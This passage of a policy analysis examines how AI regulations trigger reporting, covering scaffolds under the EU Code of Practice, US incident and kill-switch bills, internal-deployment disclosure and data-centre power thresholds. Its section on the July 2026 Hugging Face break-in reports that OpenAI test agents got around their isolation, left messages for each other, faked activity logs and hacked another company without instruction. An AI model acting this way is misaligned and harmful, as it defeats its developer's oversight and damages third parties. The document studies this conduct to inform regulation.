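The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". The Commission could designate such a model as upper-tier, but the duties would then fall on the company that trained it, even if somebody else had built the dangerous scaffold.

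### Who has to test and report

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted, contains the most detailed duties concerning scaffolds. This chapter applies to providers of upper-tier models. Signing the code is optional, and a provider can show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

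Although the chapter covers models, not systems, signatories accept that a risk assessment should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others may build the model into. They must run quick tests at trigger points they choose, which can include a change in the model's tools or other means of acting. They must report to the AI Office how they got the model to perform at its best in tests, and explain what they assumed about its use in AI systems.

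After release, a signatory must update its report if the model's capabilities change materially, such as through "access to additional tools", or if the way systems integrate the model changes materially. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. It might argue that a new tool changes only its product and not the model, which would let it release the tool first and update the report afterwards.

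Whether anyone must tell the EU about a new scaffold for an old model therefore depends on who built it and on the model underneath:

| Situation | Model's provider, if it signed the Code | Scaffold's builder |
|---|---|---|
| The provider adds a strong scaffold to its own upper-tier model | Must update its report if the change is material | Same company |
| An outsider builds a strong scaffold on an upper-tier model | Must update its report if the change is material, once it becomes aware | No duty |
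| Anyone builds a strong scaffold on a model below the upper tier | No duty under the safety chapter | No duty |

In California, New York and Illinois, a new scaffold probably doesn't require a new transparency report either, because on an ordinary reading it doesn't modify the model.

The second row of the table depends on the provider finding out. Under the Code, model providers must give downstream companies information about a model, in most cases within 14 days of a request, but downstream companies don't have to send back what they learn about its abilities. Providers must make it easy for downstream companies to report serious incidents. They have to look for everything else themselves, and the Code suggests methods such as watching software repositories, public forums and leaderboards. Land published his code and put his system on a public leaderboard, so OpenAI could hardly have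 missed it. A scaffold that a company keeps private would be much harder to spot.

### Margins, re-tests and duties on builders

Testing with a strong scaffold is the most direct remedy, and it costs little compared with training. Land's entire run on the semi-private puzzles cost less than $5,000. But a test can use only the scaffolds available at the time, so the Code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that miss some of a model's ability and for later improvements. METR (2025), a research organization that tests AI models, includes both measures in an example framework for a hypothetical developer, which draws on the Code and California's law.

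The Code gives no figure for the margin, and these cases suggest that choosing one would be difficult. Land's system scored 20 points more than GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting. A 20-point margin would have been too small for Sol, which gained 25 points from two settings, and for Astra, which gained 36 at maximum effort. A fixed number of points also means little near the top of a scale.

A minimum standard for the tests might do more. In July, Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with the settings in OpenAI's own products. Developers have more reason to find the best scaffold before advertising a score than before testing for dangerous abilities. A regulator could require safety tests to use a scaffold at least as good as the one behind the developer's published results.

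Re-testing at fixed intervals would catch scaffolds that arrive after release. Under the Code, signatories must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless the model's capabilities haven't changed, a better model is less than a month away, or the model is about as safe as one already assessed. Scaffolds can appear much faster than that. Land built his final system with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and submitted it on the 15th. ARC Prize published its score for Claude Opus 5 in late July 2026, and by September TNW had reported that NVIDIA's system cleared every level using that model. The six-month rule also stops applying once a model is no longer among its maker's most capable, although people may keep building scaffolds for it for years.

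A duty on system builders would cover Land, but also almost everyone who writes software around a model, and nobody has a good way to distinguish a prompt from a scaffold. A spending threshold wouldn't help, because Land's costs were tiny. Williams and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarizes, argue that voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers should come before direct regulation of companies that modify or scaffold models. Ansari counts scaffold builders as a separate group of possible adversaries, alongside developers, companies that run models and end users.

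Under a narrower duty, builders would have to tell the model's provider when their system does much better than the provider's published results in a dangerous field, such as breaking into computers. The provider would then have to consider updating its own report. Builders who had not run such a test would have nothing to report. Careless or secretive builders would still fail to report, and a builder could avoid the duty by not testing.

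### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

Land expects the advantage of systems like his over the best single model to shrink as models improve, and on his benchmark it has. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 alone scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), compared with 72.9 for his system. Single models have also improved quickly in ARC Prize's own tests on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 for Opus 4.7. Opus 5 later reached 30.2, and Astra 62.7 in the Standard harness. If this continues, a scaffold only provides early access to what the next model will do without one, and regulators could concentrate on models.

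But people keep applying scaffolds to harder tasks. By the time Opus 5 had overtaken Land's system on ARC-AGI-2, it was scoring far higher on ARC-AGI-3 inside NVIDIA's software than in ARC Prize's own tests, though the two tests used different games. Better context management also helped the stronger of OpenAI's two models more. It raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3, closing 29 per cent of the distance to a perfect score, and Astra's from 62.7 to 98.6 at maximum effort, closing 96 per cent. Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of scaffold gains across several generations of models, but researchers at DeepMind and Epoch AI expect the gap between a model on its own and the same model in a well-designed system to widen.

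Even a temporary advantage matters to a government that wants early warning. Land submitted his system in December 2025, seven months before ARC Prize published Opus 5's score. For part of that time, a person with a few thousand dollars could get better results than any single model on the leaderboard.

Strong models have also begun to write parts of their own scaffolds. ARC Prize tested Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program for finding its way, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on screen. ARC Prize cautions that these results reflect the model and its tools together. But Astra wrote those tools during the game, so a rule requiring people to report new scaffolds could have applied only to the user who started the run.

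## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: models in use before any release

ARC Prize could publish Astra's scores because OpenAI was bringing the model to market. But a company can also train, test and use a model it never releases, and outsiders may not know the model exists. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and data sets. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the attack and never planned to.

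### The break-in and the warning signs before it

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began reinforcement learning on several research models in May and June. It describes one of them, Internal Model 1, as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. Many agents, each a copy of a model with its own task, ran at the same time. OpenAI meant to keep most of them off the internet and apart from each other, but they found ways around both restrictions.

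In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see the models' full ability. Some agents could not solve their tasks and went looking for the answers elsewhere. Between 10 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's systems, although no human had told them to. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but Internal Model 1 did most of the damage.

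Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the main model was "never intended for public release" and that the company had deactivated it.

There had been signs of trouble for two months. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behavior in late May. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident, fixed the flaws it knew about and let testing resume. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not realize agents had been communicating.

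Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research also investigated, working at OpenAI's offices for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they counted about 1,200 agents that found a shared message board and 700 that joined the attack. They could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so public knowledge of the earlier signs comes mostly from OpenAI.

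### What each kind of trigger would have shown

A government that relied on releases would have learned nothing about Internal Model 1 before the attack. Data center reports might have shown that OpenAI had enough chips, but not what the agents were doing on them. A company-based trigger would have covered OpenAI whatever model it ran, though the government would have learned only what the company was required to report.

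With a compute threshold, the answer depends on when the duty starts. OpenAI has not published an operation count for Internal Model 1. If the count was above 10^26, the model was a frontier model under California law, but the state doesn't require developers to announce a training run. Executive Order 14110 did, and if it had still been in force, a report on the planned training might have led officials to ask how OpenAI kept its agents isolated.

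Even that order might have missed the model. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning runs, and if they started from a model it had already trained, the company could have argued that they didn't count under the order. A report on planned training also couldn't have described behavior that first appeared on 12 May. To learn about that behavior, a government would have needed a rule requiring the company to report internal problems.

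### Why California received no report

California has such a duty, for what SB 53 calls critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply the law's definition, which New York and Illinois share, to the break-in. Three of the four categories require physical injury or very large losses. The remaining category applies when a model meets all of these conditions:

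- It uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.
- Its behavior demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought deception was arguable, because the agents might simply have used every means they had. The case for deception is stronger now, since Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The evaluation tested hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the second condition is probably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception too broadly when it describes the law as expressly excluding this kind of evaluation. Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

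The state decided that the attack did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI later asked for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the law for having the order backwards, because officials often need the information in a report to tell whether a model deceived its developer, or what risk that implies. They would require reports of unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even when nobody has been harmed.

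California's SB 53 requires large developers to file summaries of internal-use risk whether or not an incident has occurred. They file these through the state's cybersecurity center, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the interval as quarterly. In California and New York, a developer's published framework must also explain how it assesses the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

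OpenAI's summary for the spring could have mentioned the events of May only if the company had assessed them as a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible did not yet understand them. The summaries contain conclusions without the underlying test data, and the state has no independent way to check them. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so the public can't see what OpenAI sent.

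### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917. They cited the break-in as an example of the risks the bill addresses, but Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order a shutdown, and a company that defied the order would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, includes a power to halt internal use.

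H.R. 9917 would apply to an event like the break-in only if the company, the system and the incident all qualified:

- The company must run a covered AI system, offer it to others, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.
- The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at current US cloud prices.
- The incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It can be interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, pursuit of an unintended goal, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

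It is unclear whether Internal Model 1 would qualify as a covered system. The bill defines a covered system by cost alone, so a model that nobody outside the company can use could count. But the company must also offer "such technology" to others and earn money from it. If that requirement applies to each system separately, the bill excludes a model that has never been sold. It would also exempt every new product, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. Congress more likely means a company's covered systems taken together, in which case an unreleased model could be covered.

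At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler estimated, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and more as computing became cheaper. However, the bill refers to computing power used to develop a system, which may include experiments as well as the final training run.

The exemption for testing is the greater obstacle, and it would also cover GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack. A prosecutor could argue that the agents left the test when they entered Hugging Face's servers, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment". But the agents were still working on test tasks, OpenAI began stopping the runs only on 19 July, and the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The bill as drafted probably doesn't cover the break-in. In late November, when the bill was in committee, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)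 still listed this as an open question.

The bill might cover the events of May better. Agents first got around their restrictions during training runs, which are not obviously tests. The bill counts it as a loss of control when a system pursues an unintended goal by changing its safety restrictions without permission. OpenAI's team noticed the behavior in late May, so a report would have been due by about mid-June, more than three weeks before the break-in. This assumes that the model was a covered system and that what one team saw made the company "aware".

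Homeland Security could update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system every year, and would have to consider how companies deploy their models. It could not update the definition of an incident, so narrowing the testing exemption would require an amendment.

### Triggers for incidents and for dangerous capabilities

Moran had introduced a different bill on 25 June, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would use capability or other thresholds to decide which models to cover. The reporting duty would apply to those models whether or not the developer had released them.

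The developer would have to report a model's attempts to escape oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorized access, as well as near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. It would also have to report some capabilities before anything had gone wrong, such as the ability to materially help with major cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

| | State laws | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
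|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than $100 million of computing power | Set by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Does a dangerous ability trigger a report? | No | No | Yes |
| Exemption for tests | Deception in a test designed to elicit it | All structured testing | Escape or deception that only a test designed for it elicits, if the model isn't in production and the behavior is no guide to its conduct there |
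| Deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 7 days |
| Would it cover the break-in? | No, according to California | Probably not | Probably |

The Incident Reporting Act would probably cover the break-in because OpenAI's evaluation was not designed to make agents escape and attack another company. If the Secretary had already brought the model under the Act, the behavior in May would also have counted, and a report would have been due in early June.

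A capability trigger can give an earlier warning than an incident trigger, but it depends on the developer testing the model well and interpreting the results honestly. It may also become less useful over time, because once every leading model can help with serious cyberattacks, a report of that ability gives officials little new information. An incident trigger depends on someone noticing the incident and reporting it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. A law can't make a company report what its staff have not recognized, but a deadline gives the company a reason to make sure its teams share what they notice.

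### Work done by unreleased models

Companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, by its own calculation, its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so a registry of releases would not list that model unless OpenAI changed its mind.

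The Incident Reporting Act would cover models that speed up AI research, but only if they show this ability "when unprompted". A model that staff assigned to lead research might therefore not trigger a report.

Kwon and Casper argue that models used inside a company can be riskier than the same models outside it. Staff may use versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and may connect them to private code or let them start training runs. The company's choices about internal use also shape its next products. Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found three gaps.

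California and New York require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively", so it is unclear which internal uses require a review. The federal bill covers developers whether or not they release a model, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

The rules also require companies to assess a model at fixed points, but companies keep changing it in between. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company classes each change as minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary.

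Regulators still don't know what to ask for. The federal bill would let them demand code, training data and model parameters, but only from developers they know about. The statement New York requires from large developers solves part of the problem, but it doesn't list the models they use internally. SB 53's whistleblower protections may help more, because staff can see internal models that regulators can't.

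### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

Kwon and Casper, drawing on earlier legal work by Matteo Pistillo, argue that the AI Act covers most internal use. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use". For general-purpose models, its scope rules mention only placing a model on the market. But Recital 97 in the preamble treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company would usually be doing this when it connects an unreleased model to its code and tools and sets it to work.

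Others doubt that the Act would have applied to Internal Model 1. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the duties for upper-tier models start when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with this one.

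These positions conflict less than they seem. Kwon and Casper accept that the Act exempts testing before deployment, and OpenAI was testing the model. The exemption would be much harder to apply to a model that writes a company's software every day. But Kwon and Casper's argument for covering such a model relies on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties. They also acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested.

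The Code of Practice goes further on incidents. Providers that sign it, as OpenAI has, accept duties that apply throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach is five days, according to The Next Web. But the Code applies only to models that the Act covers, and the detailed report on a model's abilities is due only when the model goes on the market. The Commission may have an easier route with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the dispute over unreleased models doesn't affect that model.

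OpenAI has filed an EU report about a separate incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki. According to The Next Web, nobody has explained which duty the report came under.

### A proposal for disclosure

SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk without specifying much about their contents. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest what developers should report in four areas:

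- Capabilities: how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skills, and how much of the company's internal inference they use.
- Usage: what tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety measures: how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if a model can fool the monitors.
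- Governance: who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to worrying behavior.

Companies would report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The public would get summaries, and regulators or auditors would get the details in confidence. Charnock and colleagues offer evidence that outside scrutiny can help. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems found several new weaknesses.

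Their definition of an internally deployed model covers models that do sensitive work, such as AI research, producing training data or evaluating other models. Internal Model 1 was itself being evaluated, so the definition might leave it out. Even so, a regulator who had read OpenAI's plan for responding to worrying behavior could have asked what happens when one team sees an agent using the internet without permission.

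### Objections to reporting internal use

Companies have legitimate trade secrets, and a report could reveal a new training method or a large run long before release. The usual answer is to keep reports confidential. California must consider trade secrets before it shares reports with other parts of government, and the Incident Reporting Act would preserve trade-secret protection. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear, drug and banking regulators, which already handle sensitive commercial information. But outside experts can't check confidential reports. Arnold and Llerena credit public discussion with much of what people learned about the break-in during its first days.

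Details of safeguards could also help attackers, or a misaligned model, get past them. Charnock and colleagues would keep such details out of public reports and share them through secure channels. That reduces the risk but moves some of it to the regulator's computers. Kwon and Casper accept that governments would need secure facilities and expert staff.

A company that must report what it finds may also decide to look less carefully. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum standards for risk assessments and let companies combine and anonymize some reports. The Incident Reporting Act would stop governments from using a report to regulate or penalize the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or address a public danger.

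The most difficult objection is that internal deployment has no clear start. Staff may try a model on small tasks, give it more access and gradually come to depend on it, with no single day on which the company deploys it. Kwon and Casper suggest that the duty should depend on whether the model does work the company relies on, can reach sensitive systems, or runs with reduced safeguards. Internal Model 1 would have met the last condition during the July evaluation, but regulators would have to rely on the company to tell them so.

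Their alternative is to make the company comply once the total computation used to run a model passes a limit. That is easier to check, but it may not track risk. If a model has 500 billion active parameters, each token takes about 10^12 operations, so a limit of 10^24 would allow a trillion tokens. If 1,200 agents each wrote 10 million tokens, they would use about 1 per cent of that limit. A limit low enough to cover them would also cover much routine testing.

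## The 50-megawatt bill and the 2023 cluster rule: reporting data centers instead of models

Every method so far has run on chips in a building that uses electricity, including pre-training, reinforcement learning, generating long answers, using a teacher model to write text for its student, and running agents only inside the company. A facility-based trigger requires a report on any data center or chip cluster above a certain size, whatever runs there, so changing methods does not exempt a developer from reporting.

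It is harder to say how much a government learns from knowing that a large data center exists. The United States briefly had a rule requiring companies to report them, and a bill now in Congress would create another, though its sponsors wrote it to protect the environment.

### The cluster rule and its proposed successor

Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the government. According to the Federal Register, the rule applied to clusters of machines in a single data center, connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The Secretary of Commerce could later change these conditions.

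The condition on links distinguished a cluster that can train one large model from a building full of unrelated servers. Chips training a model together constantly exchange updates to its parameters, and slow links leave them waiting.

An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit numbers, so the executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second is about 100,000 H100s. In 8-bit numbers, it is about 50,000. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order* notes that the order did not say which precision to use.

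A cluster at the threshold would reach 10^26 operations in 33 days at 35 per cent utilization. A cluster half that size would not have to be reported, although it could do the same run in 66 days. The order's compute threshold would still have covered the run itself, so each rule covered some of what the other missed.

Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would notify Commerce every quarter of any cluster above the threshold that it had acquired or planned to acquire in the next six months. It would then have 30 days to answer Commerce's questions. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that answering would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

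The proposal raised the required link speed to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with 200-gigabit links. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, so several buildings with fast enough links between them could arguably count as one cluster. It still didn't specify the numerical precision.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that proposed rulemaking under the order stopped that day. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version of the reporting rule.

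### The 50-megawatt bill

Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced H.R. 9183 on 8 June 2026, and Senator Edward Markey introduced a Senate version, S. 4727, the next day. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), covers any facility with a rated capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts that houses equipment for AI training, fine-tuning, inference or deployment at scale. Adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites count as one facility.

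Because the definition includes inference, a company could not avoid the bill by doing less pre-training and running its models for longer. The definition may cover too much, because it sets no minimum share of a building's power that must go to AI. A company might have to report a 60-megawatt data center that mainly hosts websites if the building also runs some AI models at scale.

The operator would report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year on electricity and water use, pollution, electronic waste, noise and light. The EPA would write the detailed requirements, which would have to cover electricity capacity, power sources, performance per watt and "carbon intensity per task". The agency would publish the reports except for confidential commercial information. If an operator sent no report within six months of the deadline, the EPA could impose a penalty based on the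 size of the operator's facilities and the length of the delay.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that the bill sets no amount for the penalty and authorizes no extra money. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary and had no power threshold.

In late November 2026 the House bill was still in its two committees. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They will then be in the majority, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects new bills on data centers' energy use and environmental effects, but calls the timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation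 In The New Congress*, 2026).

The threshold could also change. Another House bill, on who pays for new power lines, sets its own at 100 megawatts. It passed the House 417 to 3 before stalling in the Senate.

### Converting megawatts to operations

A power threshold can be converted into a training threshold with a few assumptions. Suppose each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. A 50-megawatt building then has power for about 35,000 of them. If each chip does 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit numbers, and the chips reach 35 per cent of that speed, the time for a run of 10^26 operations is:

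10^26 / (35,000 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 8.2 million seconds, or about 94 days

So a building at about the bill's 50-megawatt threshold could train a model to California's threshold in three months if all its chips worked on one run. Training in 8-bit numbers would halve that time, and newer chips that do more work per watt would also shorten it. On the same assumptions, the cluster rule's 100,000 H100s would need 140 megawatts, so the bill would apply to much smaller sites than the cluster rule would.

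A developer with more time, or a smaller model, needs less power:

| Work | H100-class chips and time | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in about three months | 35,000 | 50 MW |
| 10^26 operations in a year | 9,000 | 13 MW |
| 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about three months | 3,500 | 5 MW |
| Training gpt-oss-120b (2.1 million chip-hours) in 90 days | 970 | 1.4 MW |
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, 198 hours | 512 | 0.7 MW |

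The last row assumes that DeepSeek's H800 chips used as much power as H100s. A data center with a seventieth of the bill's 50-megawatt threshold could have housed the training run that produced R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics.

Developers often do such runs in much larger data centers, which would have to report. But the run would barely show up in the reported figures, because it used roughly 140 megawatt-hours, about 0.03 per cent of what a 50-megawatt site can use in a year.

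### What an AI regulator could learn

The reports would give an AI regulator a list of the country's large AI data centers, with their operators and electricity use. The statement that large developers file in New York identifies the company but not its computing sites.

A regulator could also estimate the most computation a site could have done. A 50-megawatt site running all year uses 438 gigawatt-hours. At the H100's peak speed and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is enough electricity for about 1.1 × 10^27 operations, or 3.9 × 10^26 at 35 per cent utilization. The regulator could compare this limit with what the site's users declared, as an auditor can with cloud invoices. But the estimate depends on performance per watt, and the bill doesn't specify how operators should measure it.

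The reports would not have to list the chips or name the models. The building's operator, often a cloud company or a landlord, would submit them and would not have to name the AI developer that rents the machines. Carbon intensity per task might reveal something about how the chips are used, but an operator that rents them out may not know what tasks its customers run.

Annual reports would also arrive late. A 50-megawatt site that opened in January could do almost four runs of 10^26 operations by the end of the year. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have been much better for early warning, because it covered clusters that companies planned to acquire. It would also have given the information to an agency that could then ask about safety tests and the security of a model's parameters. Under the bill, an AI regulator would have to use the EPA's public data or ask the EPA for more.

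### Observation from outside

Researchers can find the largest sites without a reporting law. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors or on the roof, where it shows up in satellite images. Epoch AI uses these images and building permits to estimate the power capacity of large AI data centers. In September 2026 it ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. On the assumptions above, a site of that size could power about 680,000 H100s and do 10^26 operations in five days.

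Colossus 2 is about 19 times the bill's threshold, so a mandatory report would add little to what people already know about its size. The bill would help more with sites of 50 to 100 megawatts, which are easier to mistake for ordinary data centers. Satellite images don't show how many chips are installed, and permits show only what a company plans to build.

A government can also measure electricity directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as usable now for rough detection, and notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat. Its example of a training run is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, or 0.3 per cent of the bill's threshold, so a rule based on power would have missed the run unless the data center as a whole used enough power to qualify.

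### Reports from cloud providers

A cloud provider can supply the customer's name, which a facility report lacks. Order 14110 told Commerce to propose rules requiring American providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that might help with cyberattacks. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers report such customers and check their identities.

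Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the order's conditions. A foreign customer's model trained with that many operations on 60,000 H100s would have fallen outside the definition, at least if the cluster's capacity was measured in 16-bit operations. The definition did not cover American customers at all, although the order's other rules required developers to report their own training.

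Commerce returned to rented computing power on 16 November 2026 with an interim rule on chip exports. Suppliers need a license if they know their chips are going to a data center that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country on a restricted list. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, explains that the rule counts linked sites together if they share resources or balance work between them. If a data center refuses to give information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

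The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it uses. An H100 has about 16,000 TPP with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so this unit avoids the ambiguity in the 2023 order. The threshold is 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. On the assumptions above, 750 chips use about 1 megawatt and would do 8.3 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is less than the EU's threshold for a single model, so the rule covers much smaller projects than the other thresholds do.

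Commerce could set the threshold this low because it applies only to customers from certain countries. Applying the same threshold to every customer would overwhelm an office with reports on ordinary businesses. Reports under the rule also identify the customer and its owners, but not the models it trains.

Commerce had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had also supported a bill that would have given it the authority to regulate this service. A company that challenges the rule can cite both facts.

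Customer checks work only if providers share what they find. According to the hardware survey, a customer that one provider turns away can split its work among several others. An agency that received every provider's reports could add up the customer's total, but only if the customer used the same name with each provider or the checks revealed who owned each account.

### Working out what runs in a building

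Software can help identify the work a cluster does without looking at the data or code, because training uses the chips' arithmetic units, memory and network in typical patterns. The hardware survey reports that classifiers using these patterns have recognized AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. Another clue is the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total.

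Even so, a 95 per cent accurate classifier would raise many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 2,000 large jobs, 100 of which are AI training, and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of job. It would flag 95 training jobs and 95 others, so half the alarms would be wrong. The published tests also used cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their training. The classifiers do worse when training is spread over several providers.

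Power data alone is weaker evidence, because climate models and molecular simulations also keep many chips busy for weeks. The survey found no published study of how often a power-based detector mistakes such work for AI training.

The classifier results are about telling training from other work in general. A regulator would often need to tell training from inference specifically, and new training methods make this harder. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, which is inference and can take more than half the operations. The chips doing this would look much like chips answering customers' questions, as would chips running a teacher model that writes text to train a student model.

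*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favors strict limits on training. In his view, current methods sharply separate training from inference, but later methods may blur the distinction. If dangerous models already existed, his proposed regime would also need to monitor inference, which he thinks would be much harder than monitoring training.

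A facility report avoids this problem because it doesn't distinguish between the two. The regulator would have to ask companies what each site was for, and their answers would be as hard to check as other self-reported figures.

### Splitting a run across sites

Under a facility-based threshold, a developer can avoid reporting by keeping each site below the limit. Three 20-megawatt sites could together power about 43,000 H100s, enough to do 10^26 operations in 77 days if they worked as efficiently as a single site. The bill could still cover them if the EPA counted sites linked by a network as "otherwise connected," a phrase the bill doesn't define. Commerce's remote-access rule is clearer because it covers digitally linked sites that share work.

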